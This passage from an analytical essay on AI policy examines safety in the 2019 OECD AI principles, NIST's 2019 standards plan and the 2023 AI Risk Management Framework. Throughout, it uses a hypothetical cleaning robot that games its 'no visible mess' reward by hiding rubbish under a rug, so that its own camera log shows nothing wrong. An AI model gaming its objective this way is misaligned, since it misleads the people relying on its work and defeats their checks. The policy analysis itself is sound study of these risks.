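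The chapter's discussion of robustness is about attackers, who can poison the data a system learns from, or make a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that the system is almost certain it shows a gibbon. A sticker on a stop sign might similarly cause a car to misread it. The section on robustness, security and safety does not cover systems that pursue the wrong goal without being attacked.

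Under clause (b), AI actors should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system, so that people can analyse its results and answer questions about them. Traceability differs from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular result. The OECD describes traceability as keeping records about the data, such as their source and how they were cleaned, but not necessarily keeping the data themselves. An auditor can check such records fairly easily. They help people find out what went wrong and avoid repeating it, although they do not make a system safe.

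Clause (c) asks AI actors to manage risk systematically and continuously, in each phase of a system's life. The phases are design (including data and models), verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The risks include "privacy, digital security, safety and bias". The OECD's book breaks risk management into six steps:

1. Define the system's objectives, functions or properties.
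2. Identify the people it affects and the people responsible for it.
3. Assess the possible benefits and harms to them.
4. Choose ways to reduce the risks, in proportion to the risks and with the organisation's own goals in mind.
5. Put these into practice.
6. Monitor the results and feed them back.

Safety therefore has two roles in the same principle. It is in the title and required by clause (a), but it is also the third of four risks in clause (c), next to privacy and bias, which principle 1.2 already covers. The OECD did not rank the four, so a company could fill forty pages of its risk register with privacy and one with safety, and still truthfully say that it had applied a systematic approach to all of them. That alone would not satisfy clause (a), which applies however the company divides its effort. But an auditor can check a risk register in an afternoon, while checking that a system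 poses no unreasonable risk could take years. I expect clause (c) to get more of the work because it is easier to check, and safety has a weaker position in that clause.

The book identifies a risk that a simple register would miss, which is that a small error can do a lot of harm if many people are exposed to it. If the same few AI tools are used to decide on loans, insurance and background checks, one mistake can get a person refused repeatedly. The OECD therefore wanted policymakers to consider the total harm as well as the harm in each case.

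### The cleaning robot under principle 1.4

The Recommendation defines an AI system as a machine-based system that influences a real or virtual environment by making predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition has lasted, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of such definitions, traces most of those in regulations and standards to a handful of sources, most notably a well-known textbook and the expert group's scoping paper.

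For most purposes "human-defined objectives" is harmless. It separates the people who decide what a machine is for from the machine that carries it out, and so leaves someone to hold responsible. But it treats the objective as given, and Amodei and colleagues had traced two of their five kinds of accident to a wrong objective. The phrase also does not distinguish between the objective that people state and the one that they have in mind. (The OECD dropped "human-defined" when it revised the definition in 2023.)

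Suppose that a company rewards its office-cleaning robot for seeing no mess, and the robot learns to push rubbish under a rug. The robot is an AI system under the 2019 definition, since humans defined its objective, and it meets that objective perfectly. The office is still dirty. Here is how the words of principle 1.4 apply to it:

| Words or requirement | Does it catch the hidden mess? |
|---|---|
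| "robust" | No. The OECD's meaning is withstanding adverse conditions, and this is an ordinary office. |
| "secure" | No. Nobody has attacked the robot. |
| "function appropriately" | Yes, if the test is what the company wanted. No, if the test is the reward it wrote down. |
| "unreasonable safety risk" | Only if the mess could hurt someone, e.g. broken glass under the rug. |
| traceability | Not by itself, though it helps to explain the problem once someone finds it. |
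| risk management | Only if someone questions the objective, or looks under the rug. |

"Appropriately" is the most useful word in the principle for this purpose. NIST's older definition of trustworthiness referred to "designed behavior", which suggests comparing the robot with its specification. The vagueness of "appropriately" helps here because a judge or an office manager can say that hiding rubbish is not an appropriate way to clean. The word is much less useful to an engineer who has to write a test beforehand, because the engineer must specify what counts as a clean office, and the company has already got that wrong once.

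Traceability has a similar weakness, because records help only if somebody starts an investigation. Good records would include the decision to reward the robot for seeing no mess, and an investigator who read them would probably understand the problem at once. But if the only record of the robot's work comes from its own camera, the log will show no mess, so nobody reading it will have a reason to investigate.

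Risk management offers two chances to catch the problem. In the first step, defining the objectives, a careful team might ask whether "no visible mess" is the same as "clean". The last step, monitoring, would work if a person occasionally lifted the rug. However, neither the Recommendation nor the six steps include these checks. A hidden mess also does not clearly fall under the listed risks of privacy, digital security, safety and bias, though the word "including" leaves the list open.

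The transparency section of the OECD's book contains an idea that would have helped more. Drawing on the writer David Weinberger, it proposes that companies declare what an AI system is optimised for, and that "critical constraints" such as safety and fairness limit the optimisation. For example, a robot labelled "optimised to see no mess" would worry an attentive buyer. Principle 1.3, which is about explaining outcomes to the people they affect, did not include this declaration. The declaration would also help less where the objective sounds sensible and only goes wrong in practice.

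A fictional robot may be an unfair test of an international agreement, since staff would soon notice the smell and the company would complain to the supplier. The principle covers other accidents from the 2016 list much better. A robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet plainly poses an unreasonable safety risk, and so, most likely, does one that cleans a factory floor the way it learned to clean an office. The principle is weakest where a system appears to succeed and nobody can easily inspect the work. Such cases were rare in 2019, when few people gave AI systems long tasks to carry out alone. The OECD added a provision on systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour" to the principle in 2024.

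### Trustworthiness as a way to sell AI

The preamble argues for trustworthy AI by calling trustworthiness "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI" and by speaking of turning it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Ministers hoped that companies would compete on trustworthiness as they do on price.

The reasoning in the OECD's preamble is similar to that in the February order but improves on it. The order tied adoption to the public's trust, and the preamble also ties it to the trustworthiness of the systems. If adoption depends on trustworthiness, a company has to improve its product to sell more of it, so making the product safer also serves the company's commercial interests.

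They do so only if customers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. The National Research Council noted in 1999 that markets respond less well to qualities buyers cannot easily evaluate, and this applies here too. The OECD's book offers some evidence of the same pattern in AI, observing that people use indicators of fairness, safety and robustness less than measures of accuracy or efficiency. A buyer who compares two cleaning robots by the amount of visible mess will prefer the one that hides it. Competition can reward safety only after someone devises a measure that buyers can believe, and the Recommendation does ask governments to encourage technical standards for trustworthy AI.

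USCIB, a council of American companies with international operations, applauded the principles. Its president, Peter Robinson, singled out respect for democratic values, transparency and accountability as important safeguards, and left safety among the "other responsibilities".

### The legal weight of a Recommendation

Unlike an OECD Decision, which binds all members except those that abstain, an OECD Recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD nevertheless attributes "great moral force" to it as an expression of the political will of the countries that adhere to it. Those countries are expected to do their utmost to carry it out, and a member that does not intend to do so usually abstains. All 36 members adhered to the AI Recommendation, as did six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. A country that ignores principle 1.4 faces no penalty, and companies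 are under even less pressure, since the Recommendation only calls on them to follow the principles.

The Recommendation required the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy to develop practical guidance and report on its progress by the end of 2019, and to report within five years on how countries were implementing the Recommendation. This kind of follow-up can embarrass a government, but it doesn't give anyone the power to inspect an AI system.

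Non-binding principles like these have sometimes shaped binding law. *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (AIhub, 2019), a reprint of the OECD's announcement, gives the example of the organisation's privacy guidelines, which are also non-binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI safety. The privacy guidelines limit what data an organisation may collect and how it may use them, and legislators can copy those limits into a statute. Legislators can also copy the standard of "unreasonable safety risk", but the hard part is deciding what is unreasonable for a given kind of AI, and the principles leave that open.

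The principles spread beyond the OECD within weeks. In June 2019 ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, attached a set of G20 AI Principles to a joint statement on trade and the digital economy. They described these as "drawn from the OECD Recommendation" and non-binding, and G20 leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month. So China accepted principles that Kratsios had presented as a commitment among "like-minded democracies". The principles were probably general enough for very different governments to accept.

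The ministers said their purpose was to foster "public trust and confidence in AI technologies" and fully realise the technologies' potential, which is almost word for word the fourth principle of Trump's order. Their statement also lists challenges that AI may bring: changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need to build skills. After the OECD's preamble, this was the second time in two months that officials had left safety out of a summary, in their own words, of their concerns about AI, though both texts came with principles that called for it. I take this as a sign that safety was in the principles because any respectable list would include it, and that few ministers saw it as a pressing problem.

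## NIST's plan for AI standards, August 2019

The February order did not define "trustworthy", so NIST had to decide what the word covered. Its plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (NIST, 2019), advises federal agencies on which standards AI needs, which ones already exist and how to help produce the rest. The plan contains no standards itself, and companies could ignore it because NIST is not a regulator. It is good evidence of how a technical agency understood the new term, because NIST had to break "trustworthy" into topics that a committee of engineers could work on. Safety is in the plan twice, as its own topic and as part of trustworthiness, but the word "safety" does not appear in any of NIST's recommendations.

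### From the request for information to the final plan

NIST published a request for information on 1 May 2019, with 18 questions for the public. One was about which standards would advance the "trustworthy aspects" of AI, and NIST gave accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples. Safety was not among them, although NIST repeated the order's phrase about "safe testing" elsewhere in the request. NIST would probably have included safety in the five examples if it had seen safety as the core of trustworthiness.

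On 30 May, about 215 people attended a workshop at NIST's campus in Maryland and another 210 watched online. The speakers on the two panels came from Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, the White House, the think tank Center for Data Innovation, the Department of Transportation, and the Food and Drug Administration. The last two deal with the safety of cars and medical devices, but no panel speaker came from a group that studies AI accidents.

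The request drew 97 comments. NIST released a draft on 2 July and gave the public 17 days to respond. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 submissions on the draft, most of them from companies, trade associations and government bodies. The final plan followed on 9 August, one day before the order's deadline.

Officials presenting the work did not always mention safety. In July, according to NIST, its director Walter Copan wanted to make the most of AI "while ensuring safety, privacy and security". In the August announcement, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, Michael Kratsios of the White House called public trust, security and privacy critical to the government's approach but did not mention safety.

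### What AI safety groups asked for

People who worried about AI accidents noticed the process early but were not sure what to ask for. A post on the forum LessWrong, *NIST draft plan for AI standards development*, urged readers to send comments about safety. Its author admitted not knowing which view of safety would suit a standards board.

The most developed answer came from three organisations: the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), together with two researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They argued that companies adopt standards because customers ask for them, or to help their reputation or protect themselves from lawsuits, and that all of these reasons depend on selling something. Nobody buys basic research on how to keep future systems safe, so no customer asks for a standard on it.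 A government that measures the need for standards by listening to companies will therefore underestimate the need for safety standards. The warning applied to NIST, which drew up its tables of standards largely from what companies and other interested parties told it.

The three organisations wanted a standard for the process of developing AI as well as for the finished product. For example, before building a system, researchers could fill in a checklist that records a precise specification, the steps taken to make the system robust, and the methods for checking it. Designers could also publish a machine-readable declaration of the side effects they had considered and what they had done about them. In such a declaration, the maker of a cleaning robot would have to say whether it had considered the risk of the robot breaking vases. The organisations also asked for a national AI testbed at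 NIST, and for NIST to indicate in its plan that government contracts would later require the standards.

OpenAI (2019) proposed an "AI Safety Testbed" at NIST, with computers for benchmarking, a small robotics facility and a public collection of simulated environments. The company was then building virtual worlds with hazards, in which a simulated agent had to finish a task without causing harm. A factory might one day test a robot's software in a standard set of these worlds before using the robot near staff. OpenAI said the technical groups involved did not yet agree on what a standard for assuring an AI system's safety would be. It also suspected that developers would have to apply many safety techniques while training a system, because they could not add them afterwards.

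The Center for Human Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, saw a more fundamental problem with what it called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. People cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, and a machine that optimises a wrong one can do a great deal of harm. The centre's example was social media software that learns to maximise clicks. As an alternative, it proposed the "assistance game", a mathematical model in which the machine's payoff is the same as the human's, but the machine starts out uncertain what that payoff is. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to the human, and even to let the human switch it off.

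No standards committee could have adopted assistance games in 2019, but the centre also made more practical requests. It asked that companies publish the possible side effects of their products. It wanted outside auditors to study the users of very popular software, perhaps for up to ten years, to see whether the software was addictive or damaged their attention. It also asked that researchers have a procedure for deciding whether a dangerous result is fit to publish, and that important systems be tested by people who had not built them.

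All three submissions cited the 2016 list of accident problems, so NIST had been told about machines that pursue the wrong goal. None objected to the word "trustworthy", and OpenAI defined "trustworthiness and AI safety" together as the techniques that give people enough confidence in an autonomous system to deploy it. This does not prove that they liked the term, since people who write to an agency tend to adopt its vocabulary. But the groups with the most reason to fear that it would dilute AI safety seem to have treated the plan as an opportunity.

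### What companies asked for

Google (2019) told NIST that AI needs particular thought in four areas: fairness, explainability, privacy and security. Its introduction mentioned safety as a public concern, but safety was not one of the four. Under explainability, Google advised engineers to make the training objective match the true goal, for instance by training an alarm for an acceptable rate of false alarms instead of for accuracy. Amodei and colleagues had classed wrong objectives as a safety problem, so a document without a safety heading may still address safety.

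Microsoft's (2019) comments on the draft were mainly about the limits of standards. The company warned that engineering standards could "over-reach" into social and ethical matters, which it wanted to leave to specialists in law and ethics. It also pointed out that engineers could then measure few attributes of an AI system, and that a metric written into a standard might soon be out of date.

The Information Technology Industry Council, which represented more than 65 technology companies, argued in its *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019) that requiring one specific standard in a regulation or government contract harms competition and raises costs. It wanted agencies to refer to a range of standards instead. The safety groups wanted nearly the opposite from procurement.

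### What changed between the draft and the final plan

In July the three organisations sent NIST ten requests in a *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019). Some of these requests, and some from industry, can be traced through to the final text:

| Who asked | Request | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Three organisations | Support systems that work "in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles" | Added word for word |
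| Three organisations | Add security to the uses of testing | Added |
| Three organisations | Add fairness and accountability to the attributes | Accountability added to one list, fairness to neither |
| Three organisations | Delete the sentence that lets system owners decide on risk | Kept, with qualifications |
| Three organisations | Say that agencies should buy "safe and trustworthy" products | Not added |
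| Microsoft | Leave legal and ethical questions to specialists | Added almost word for word |
| Microsoft | Mark governance standards as already available | Done |
| Industry Council | Make interoperability an area of its own | Not done |

The first request produced the clearest gain for safety. NIST's draft had named two points of agreement, one about ethics and one about privacy, and the final plan added a third about safe systems. The added sentence is very general. It was easy to accept because it is based on the OECD principles, which the United States had just endorsed.

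In their request about testing, the three organisations said that testers should evaluate both the safety and the security of AI systems, but their replacement text added only the word "security". NIST used that text, so the passage now mentions testing for conformance, interoperability and security, and for comparing AI with human performance, but not for safety.

Dozens of others also commented, so it is hard to be sure whose comment caused which change. The matching phrases are good evidence that NIST read both groups' comments carefully. It adopted general statements from the safety groups but none of their proposals for the government to use its buying power. It also adopted Microsoft's limit on what technical standards should cover.

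### Safety in the table of standards

The main part of the plan is a table of nine areas for standards. NIST marked each area as having standards "available", "being developed" or both, and explained in the text that some areas were readier than others. The table below combines NIST's markings with its comments on readiness.

| Area | Available | Being developed | Readiness, according to NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
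| Concepts and terminology | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Data and knowledge | Yes | Yes | More ready (data) |
| Human interaction | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Metrics | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Networking | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Performance testing and reporting | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Formative |
| Risk management | Yes | Yes | Formative |
| Trustworthiness | No | Yes | Some aspects formative |

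The table appears inconsistent. NIST wrote that trustworthiness standards include requirements for safety, so if safety standards were available, at least some trustworthiness standards should have been available too. NIST said that the nine areas overlap, but it did not explain this case. The most likely explanation is that the safety entry refers mostly to older standards for machines, and the trustworthiness entry to new standards written for AI.

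The definitions of the two columns support this reading. "Available" means only that some approved standards exist in the area. "Being developed" covers standards that a committee is working on and needed standards that nobody has begun. An area could therefore qualify for both columns if it had one approved standard and needed another that nobody had begun.

For risk management, NIST cited ISO/IEC 27005, a standard on information security risks, as an example of an available standard. It predates the plan's concern with AI and was not written for AI, but it was enough for NIST to put a mark in the "available" column. NIST gave no example for safety. The three organisations had asked it to identify the standards behind every entry, which would have been very useful for safety.

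The plan's appendix lists an international committee on the safety of machinery, and American committees on driverless industrial vehicles and unmanned aircraft. A standard from such a committee might limit how hard a cleaning robot can bump into someone, but it would probably not help with a robot that hides rubbish to earn its reward. The appendix also lists ten projects of the main international committee on AI standards, known as SC 42. Their subjects include bias, robustness, risk management and an overview of trustworthiness, but none has "safety" in its title. The closest project to a general standard for AI safety was an unfinished one on fail-safe design at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

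This is why NIST could mark safety standards as available and still call the standardisation of AI safety "formative". It thought the area especially needed research, to give future standards a strong technical basis. OpenAI had said much the same in June. NIST's assessment was probably right, and it weakens one version of the complaint about dilution, because NIST had no finished body of AI safety standards to push aside.

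An official who wanted to work on AI safety standards could also cite safety's separate row without having to argue that safety was part of anything else. But NIST did not say what "safety" covered, so the word could reasonably be read as the prevention of physical injury.

### The attribute list

NIST listed the attributes of trustworthiness several times in 100 days, and never in quite the same way:

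| Text | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Request for information, May | accuracy, transparency, security, privacy, robustness |
| Draft, box on trustworthiness, July | accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety, privacy |
| Draft, note to the table, July | accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, security, reliability |
| Final plan, main text, August | accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity, security |
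| Final plan, box on trustworthiness, August | accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability |

Only accuracy and security are in all five lists. Safety is in every list except the first. Accountability is in the final plan's box but not in its main text, and NIST gave no reason for the difference. In the draft, NIST had acknowledged "much discussion" about which characteristics belong on the list, but it later removed that statement.

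The plan does not define any of these attributes. Its appendix of definitions covers only "artificial intelligence" and "AI system". Readers had to guess how accuracy differs from reliability, how reliability differs from resiliency, and what the new word "objectivity" means. The law firm Wiley Rein told its clients in *NIST's Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019) that objectivity "appears to cover issues around bias".

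If so, NIST had heard the request for fairness and chosen the word "objectivity" instead. A system for approving loans could be objective in the ordinary sense, because it applies one rule to everybody, and still be unfair, because the rule relies on biased records. "Objectivity" sounds more like something an engineer can measure. Google had told NIST that fairness has no standard definition and that people disagree about it even in simple cases.

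Transparency, one of the five examples in May, is also not named. Explainability covers part of it, but an engineer can make a system explainable to its developers without telling the public that the system exists. The OECD had asked for people to know when they are dealing with AI.

NIST did not rank the attributes or say what to do when they conflict. The National Research Council had warned in 1999 that improving one attribute can damage another. A hospital that wants the most accurate AI system may have to accept one it cannot explain. The plan leaves such choices to whoever writes or uses a particular standard.

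The draft plan often said "trustworthy AI". In the final version in August, NIST changed many of these phrases to "reliable, robust, and trustworthy", the order's wording. As a result, reliability is somewhat oddly both a part of trustworthiness and a separate item listed beside it. Safety is only a part of trustworthiness, so someone who reads the phrase alone will see reliability mentioned but not safety.

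### Technical and non-technical standards

A second, shorter table covers standards for societal and ethical considerations, governance and privacy. The table's title in the draft described these as "additional" standards that could inform policy decisions. NIST called them "non-technical" in the final plan. It marked governance and privacy standards as both available and under development, and standards for societal and ethical considerations as only under development.

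NIST explained that technical standards cannot address every social and ethical issue, and that non-technical standards can guide policy and human judgement. It wrote that people broadly agreed ethics should influence AI standards, but that it was not clear how, or whether there was enough science to write the provisions. Microsoft had asked for a clearer distinction between technical and non-technical standards, and there is a good argument for one. A committee of engineers can decide how to measure a face recognition system's error rates for different groups of people, but it has no special authority to decide whether the police should use the system.

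Safety was on the technical side of this division, which gave it an advantage over ethics because a standards body could start work on safety without first agreeing on what a good society looks like. Fairness could be included in the technical table only under another name.

But the division fits poorly with the kind of safety that the Center for Human Compatible AI had described. An auditor checking for that kind of safety would first define what counts as benefit and harm in everything a system can affect, including people's minds, and then test for it. Only the testing is technical. For the cleaning robot, someone has to decide how many broken vases are acceptable in exchange for a faster clean. NIST's tables list the measurement of safety separately from the values behind it, and the plan has no procedure for bringing them together.

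NIST's examples do not fit the division well. Its example of a standard for ethical considerations was the first project in the IEEE P7000 series. The same series includes the project on fail-safe design, which is technical, and others on transparency and algorithmic bias. Privacy is in both tables because NIST counted data privacy among the standards for data.

### Timing, levels of engagement and recommendations

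NIST warned against writing standards too early or too late. A premature standard may not reflect the state of the technology, or may rest on too little understanding of it, which could make the standard unfit for its purpose and hinder innovation. If a standard comes too late, the market will not accept it because the leading companies have already built their products in their own way. NIST therefore wanted standards to be updated regularly, and preferred standards that specify results to ones that specify methods.

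The warning applies well to safety, because a bad standard, such as one that certifies the robot that hides rubbish, can be worse than none if buyers stop checking products themselves. However, the same warning can justify waiting indefinitely, because AI changes so quickly that the technology may never settle. The three organisations had offered a partial solution to this problem by suggesting a standard for how researchers record and check their work, which depends less on a particular technology. NIST recommended research on standards for managing risk, but did not take up the idea of a standard for the research process.

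The plan describes four levels at which an agency can take part in a standards project:

- **Monitoring:** following the work.
- **Participating:** commenting and contributing, perhaps as an observer on a committee.
- **Influencing:** building relationships with the main people involved, and providing expertise.
- **Leading:** running a group, editing the standard, or taking a senior post in a standards body.

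NIST did not assign a level to any of the nine areas. It also deliberately named no standards body as a priority, because it held that each agency should decide according to its needs. So the plan gave no agency the task of leading on AI safety standards, or even monitoring them. The same was true of the other eight areas, and it follows the usual American approach to standards. But an agency is most likely to act where it has a practical need, and the safety groups had argued that a focus on practical needs would leave out basic safety research.

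The plan makes four recommendations to the government:

1. Improve knowledge, leadership and coordination on AI standards among agencies, with a coordinator to share information.
2. Fund research on how to put aspects of trustworthiness into standards and the tools that go with them.
3. Expand partnerships with companies and others to develop and use standards.
4. Work with other countries, especially "like-minded" ones, and promote American priorities abroad.

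The second recommendation was the most promising for safety, because NIST had said that safety standards needed research. It called for metrics and data sets to assess "reliability, robustness, and other trustworthy attributes", and suggested that the Commerce Department and research funders take the lead. Funders could spend research money on safety, which was one of these attributes, or spend all of it on reliability and robustness, which NIST had named. The plan has no budget and no deadlines for producing standards.

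The appendix on tools suggests which work was easiest to fund. It lists at least four tools for making neural networks robust or testing their robustness, an IBM toolkit for fairness, and a Pentagon programme on explainability. It lists nothing specifically for side effects or safe exploration, although OpenAI had pointed NIST to a set of small test environments that DeepMind had built for AI safety. NIST did recommend testbeds and benchmarks in general. Its draft said the government should "lead" in benchmarking the trustworthiness of AI, and the final plan changed "lead" to "spur".

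In the plan, NIST also asks agencies to be flexible when they choose standards for regulations and contracts. This was closer to the Industry Council's position than to that of the three organisations. They had asked for the word "principled" next to "flexible", but NIST did not add it.

### Who decides which risks to accept

NIST wrote in the draft that "it is up to system owners" to decide which risks to accept, reduce or avoid. The three organisations asked it to delete the sentence because the owner is often not the person who gets hurt. They also pointed out that makers of autonomous vehicles, for example, already have to follow regulations and standards when deciding about risk.

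NIST kept the sentence but changed it so that "system owners and users" now make the decision, "within existing regulations and policies". It also revised an earlier sentence in the same paragraph, which now mentions risk to individuals, communities and society at large.

The second change answers part of the objection, since a law can now overrule the owner. The first answers less of it, because a pedestrian is neither the owner nor the user of a self-driving car, and a person denied a loan by a bank's software does not use that software in any normal sense. Where no regulation applies, the sentence gives these people no say.

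NIST may have meant this only as a description, since it is not a regulator and the federal rules on standards leave it to the agency that regulates a product to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the sentence affects what people could expect a safety standard to contain. Two companies could follow the same standard for counting a cleaning robot's collisions while one accepted ten times as many as the other.

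## From a list of attributes to a risk procedure, 2020 to 2023

NIST's plan of August 2019 gave agencies a list of attributes that nobody had defined or ranked. By January 2023 NIST had turned the list into a procedure, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which any organisation can use to decide whether an AI system is fit to deploy. On paper, safety fared fairly well, because an organisation that follows the framework should demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it, and NIST set no such condition for privacy or fairness. But the organisation also decides how much risk it will tolerate, and the framework contains no method for a system whose behaviour in tests does not reliably predict its behaviour after deployment.

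### The White House and Congress

In November 2020, OMB issued *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, the memorandum required by the February 2019 order. It covers AI outside the federal government and sets out ten principles for agencies considering regulation. "Public trust in AI" comes first and "safety and security" ninth, though OMB did not present the list as a ranking. The fourth principle, on risk, probably matters more for safety. In it, OMB told agencies that they need not reduce every foreseeable risk and should work out which risks are acceptable.

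In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government. Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government* lists its nine principles for the AI that agencies build, buy and use outside defence and national security. The fourth is that such AI should be "safe, secure, and resilient". Agencies had to publish an inventory of their AI uses and plan either to bring each use into line with the order or to retire it. Neither the February order nor NIST's plan had set such a consequence for unsafe systems. Officials still needed a way to decide which systems were unsafe.

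The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Its definition of AI, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, is close to the OECD's and keeps the phrase "human-defined objectives". The defence act also directed NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The framework had to "establish common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness", as quoted in NIST's *A Report to Congress* from March 2022. Congress named twelve of these aspects: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability.

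NIST could have carried out the 2019 order without mentioning safety, but it now had a legal duty to define the word.

The report to Congress is less encouraging about how much work was being done. In 2019 NIST had recommended research on how to put trustworthiness into standards. By 2022 it had begun work on explainable AI, bias, secure AI, users' trust in AI, and evaluation. The four reports it named were about user trust, attacks on machine learning, the psychology of explanation, and bias. Neither the research areas nor the report titles mention safety, although better evaluation could improve it. Agencies' answers to a NIST questionnaire suggested that they took very little direct part in writing AI standards, in some cases because they lacked the resources.

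### A borrowed definition of "safe"

NIST took its definition of safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The document is a technical specification (TS), which ISO uses for subjects not yet ready for a full international standard. According to the passage NIST quotes in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

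The definition of safety in NIST's framework is wider than the one from 1999, which covered physical harm to people or property. It also includes the environment and counts danger as well as damage. Under this definition, a cleaning robot that leaves a wet mop beside an electrical outlet is unsafe even if nobody gets a shock. A robot that hides harmless rubbish under a rug still counts as safe, so the framework has the same gap as the OECD's principle 1.4.

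The phrase "under defined conditions" limits the claim of safety. Engineers need a limit like this because no machine is safe everywhere, but somebody has to define the conditions, and the claim becomes easier to meet as they get narrower. A company could define them as the conditions it has already tested. NIST partly addresses this problem under robustness, which the same vocabulary defines as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances. NIST added that a robust system should also minimise harm to people when operating in an unexpected setting, but it put robustness under the heading "valid and reliable" rather than "safe".

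### Seven characteristics

The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- **valid and reliable:** the system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it
- **safe:** it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- **secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and copes with unexpected events
- **accountable and transparent:** people can get information about the system, and someone answers for it
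- **explainable and interpretable:** people can find out how it works and what its output means
- **privacy-enhanced:** it protects people's identity, data and freedom from intrusion
- **fair, with harmful bias managed:** its developers have dealt with discrimination and other harmful bias

Compared with the 2019 lists, NIST's final list drops "objectivity", names fairness explicitly and restores privacy. NIST also stopped sorting the attributes into technical and non-technical ones. An early draft of the framework had divided them into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and principles, a split that UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) called confusing. In the final version, all seven are "socio-technical", meaning they depend on people and organisations as well as on the machine. This suits safety better than the 2019 plan,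 which had treated safety as a technical matter and kept it apart from the values people need to judge what counts as harm.

NIST's diagram of the characteristics of trustworthy AI puts "valid and reliable" underneath the others, as "a necessary condition of trustworthiness". Accountability and transparency form a column at the side because they relate to all the other characteristics. Safety is one of the five remaining blocks.

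NIST gave little argument for this arrangement beyond remarking that systems create risks when they are inaccurate or generalise poorly beyond their training. A better argument is that calling a system safe, fair or private is a prediction about how it will behave, and the evidence for that prediction is how it has behaved so far. If its performance varies unpredictably, good results last month are weak evidence of good results next month, whichever characteristic was measured.

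NIST acknowledged that a valid and reliable system can still do harm. The larger problem is its definition of validation, which it took from another ISO standard. That standard defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Someone has to write those requirements and may specify the wrong objective, so even the base of the diagram has this familiar problem. For example, a robot that sweeps rubbish under the rug is valid if the requirement is "no visible mess".

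### Trade-offs

Like the National Research Council in 1999, NIST warned that improving one characteristic can damage another. Making a system easier to interpret may expose private data. The most accurate model may be hard to interpret. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects fairness. None of these examples involves safety.

NIST wrote that organisations can use measurement to identify a trade-off but not to decide how to resolve it, which depends on the values at stake. It asked only that they resolve trade-offs openly and give reasons.

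How much this matters for safety depends on how the characteristics add up, and NIST described that in two ways. It called trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but it also asked organisations to balance the characteristics against one another. Suppose that each of the seven has a score, t₁ to t₇. On the weakest-link reading, trustworthiness is

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, t₇)

and no amount of privacy can make up for poor safety. On the balancing reading, it is closer to a weighted sum,

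T = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₇t₇

and an organisation that cares little about safety can give it a weight near zero. The complaint that the list diluted safety is a good objection to the weighted sum but has no force against the minimum.

NIST gave no scores or weights and did not choose between the two readings, but it did give safety some priority in its wording. It said risks that could kill or seriously injure someone need "the most urgent prioritization" and the most careful management. Its descriptions of the other six characteristics contain no equivalent sentence.

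### Four functions and one hospital

The procedure itself has four functions:

- **Govern:** set up the policies, responsibilities and culture for managing risk.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about the risks, and do it.

The functions break down into 72 subcategories, each a short description of an outcome. Governing continues throughout. Most users would go on to Map, then to Measure or Manage, and then repeat the process. An organisation may pick only the subcategories that suit it. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, of which users can adopt "as many – or as few" as they like, as NIST puts it. (NIST is now revising the framework, according to the notice above its online *Executive Summary* (2023).)

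Suppose a hospital buys a model to rank emergency patients by urgency. The supplier trained it mostly on young patients' records, but this hospital treats many elderly people. Some of them take beta blockers, heart drugs that can keep the pulse slow even when a patient is bleeding badly. The model has learned that a slow pulse is a good sign. In 2016 terms, this is a failure of robustness to distributional shift.

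In the Map function, the hospital's team documents the model's purpose, users and setting (Map 1.1) and its knowledge limits (Map 2.2). It then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact (Map 5.1), the two components of NIST's definition of risk. A pharmacist on the team might ask what information the model has about common drugs, which is partly why NIST recommends varied teams with expertise in the field. It matters that somebody asks, because the later safety evaluation covers the risks the team identified at this stage.

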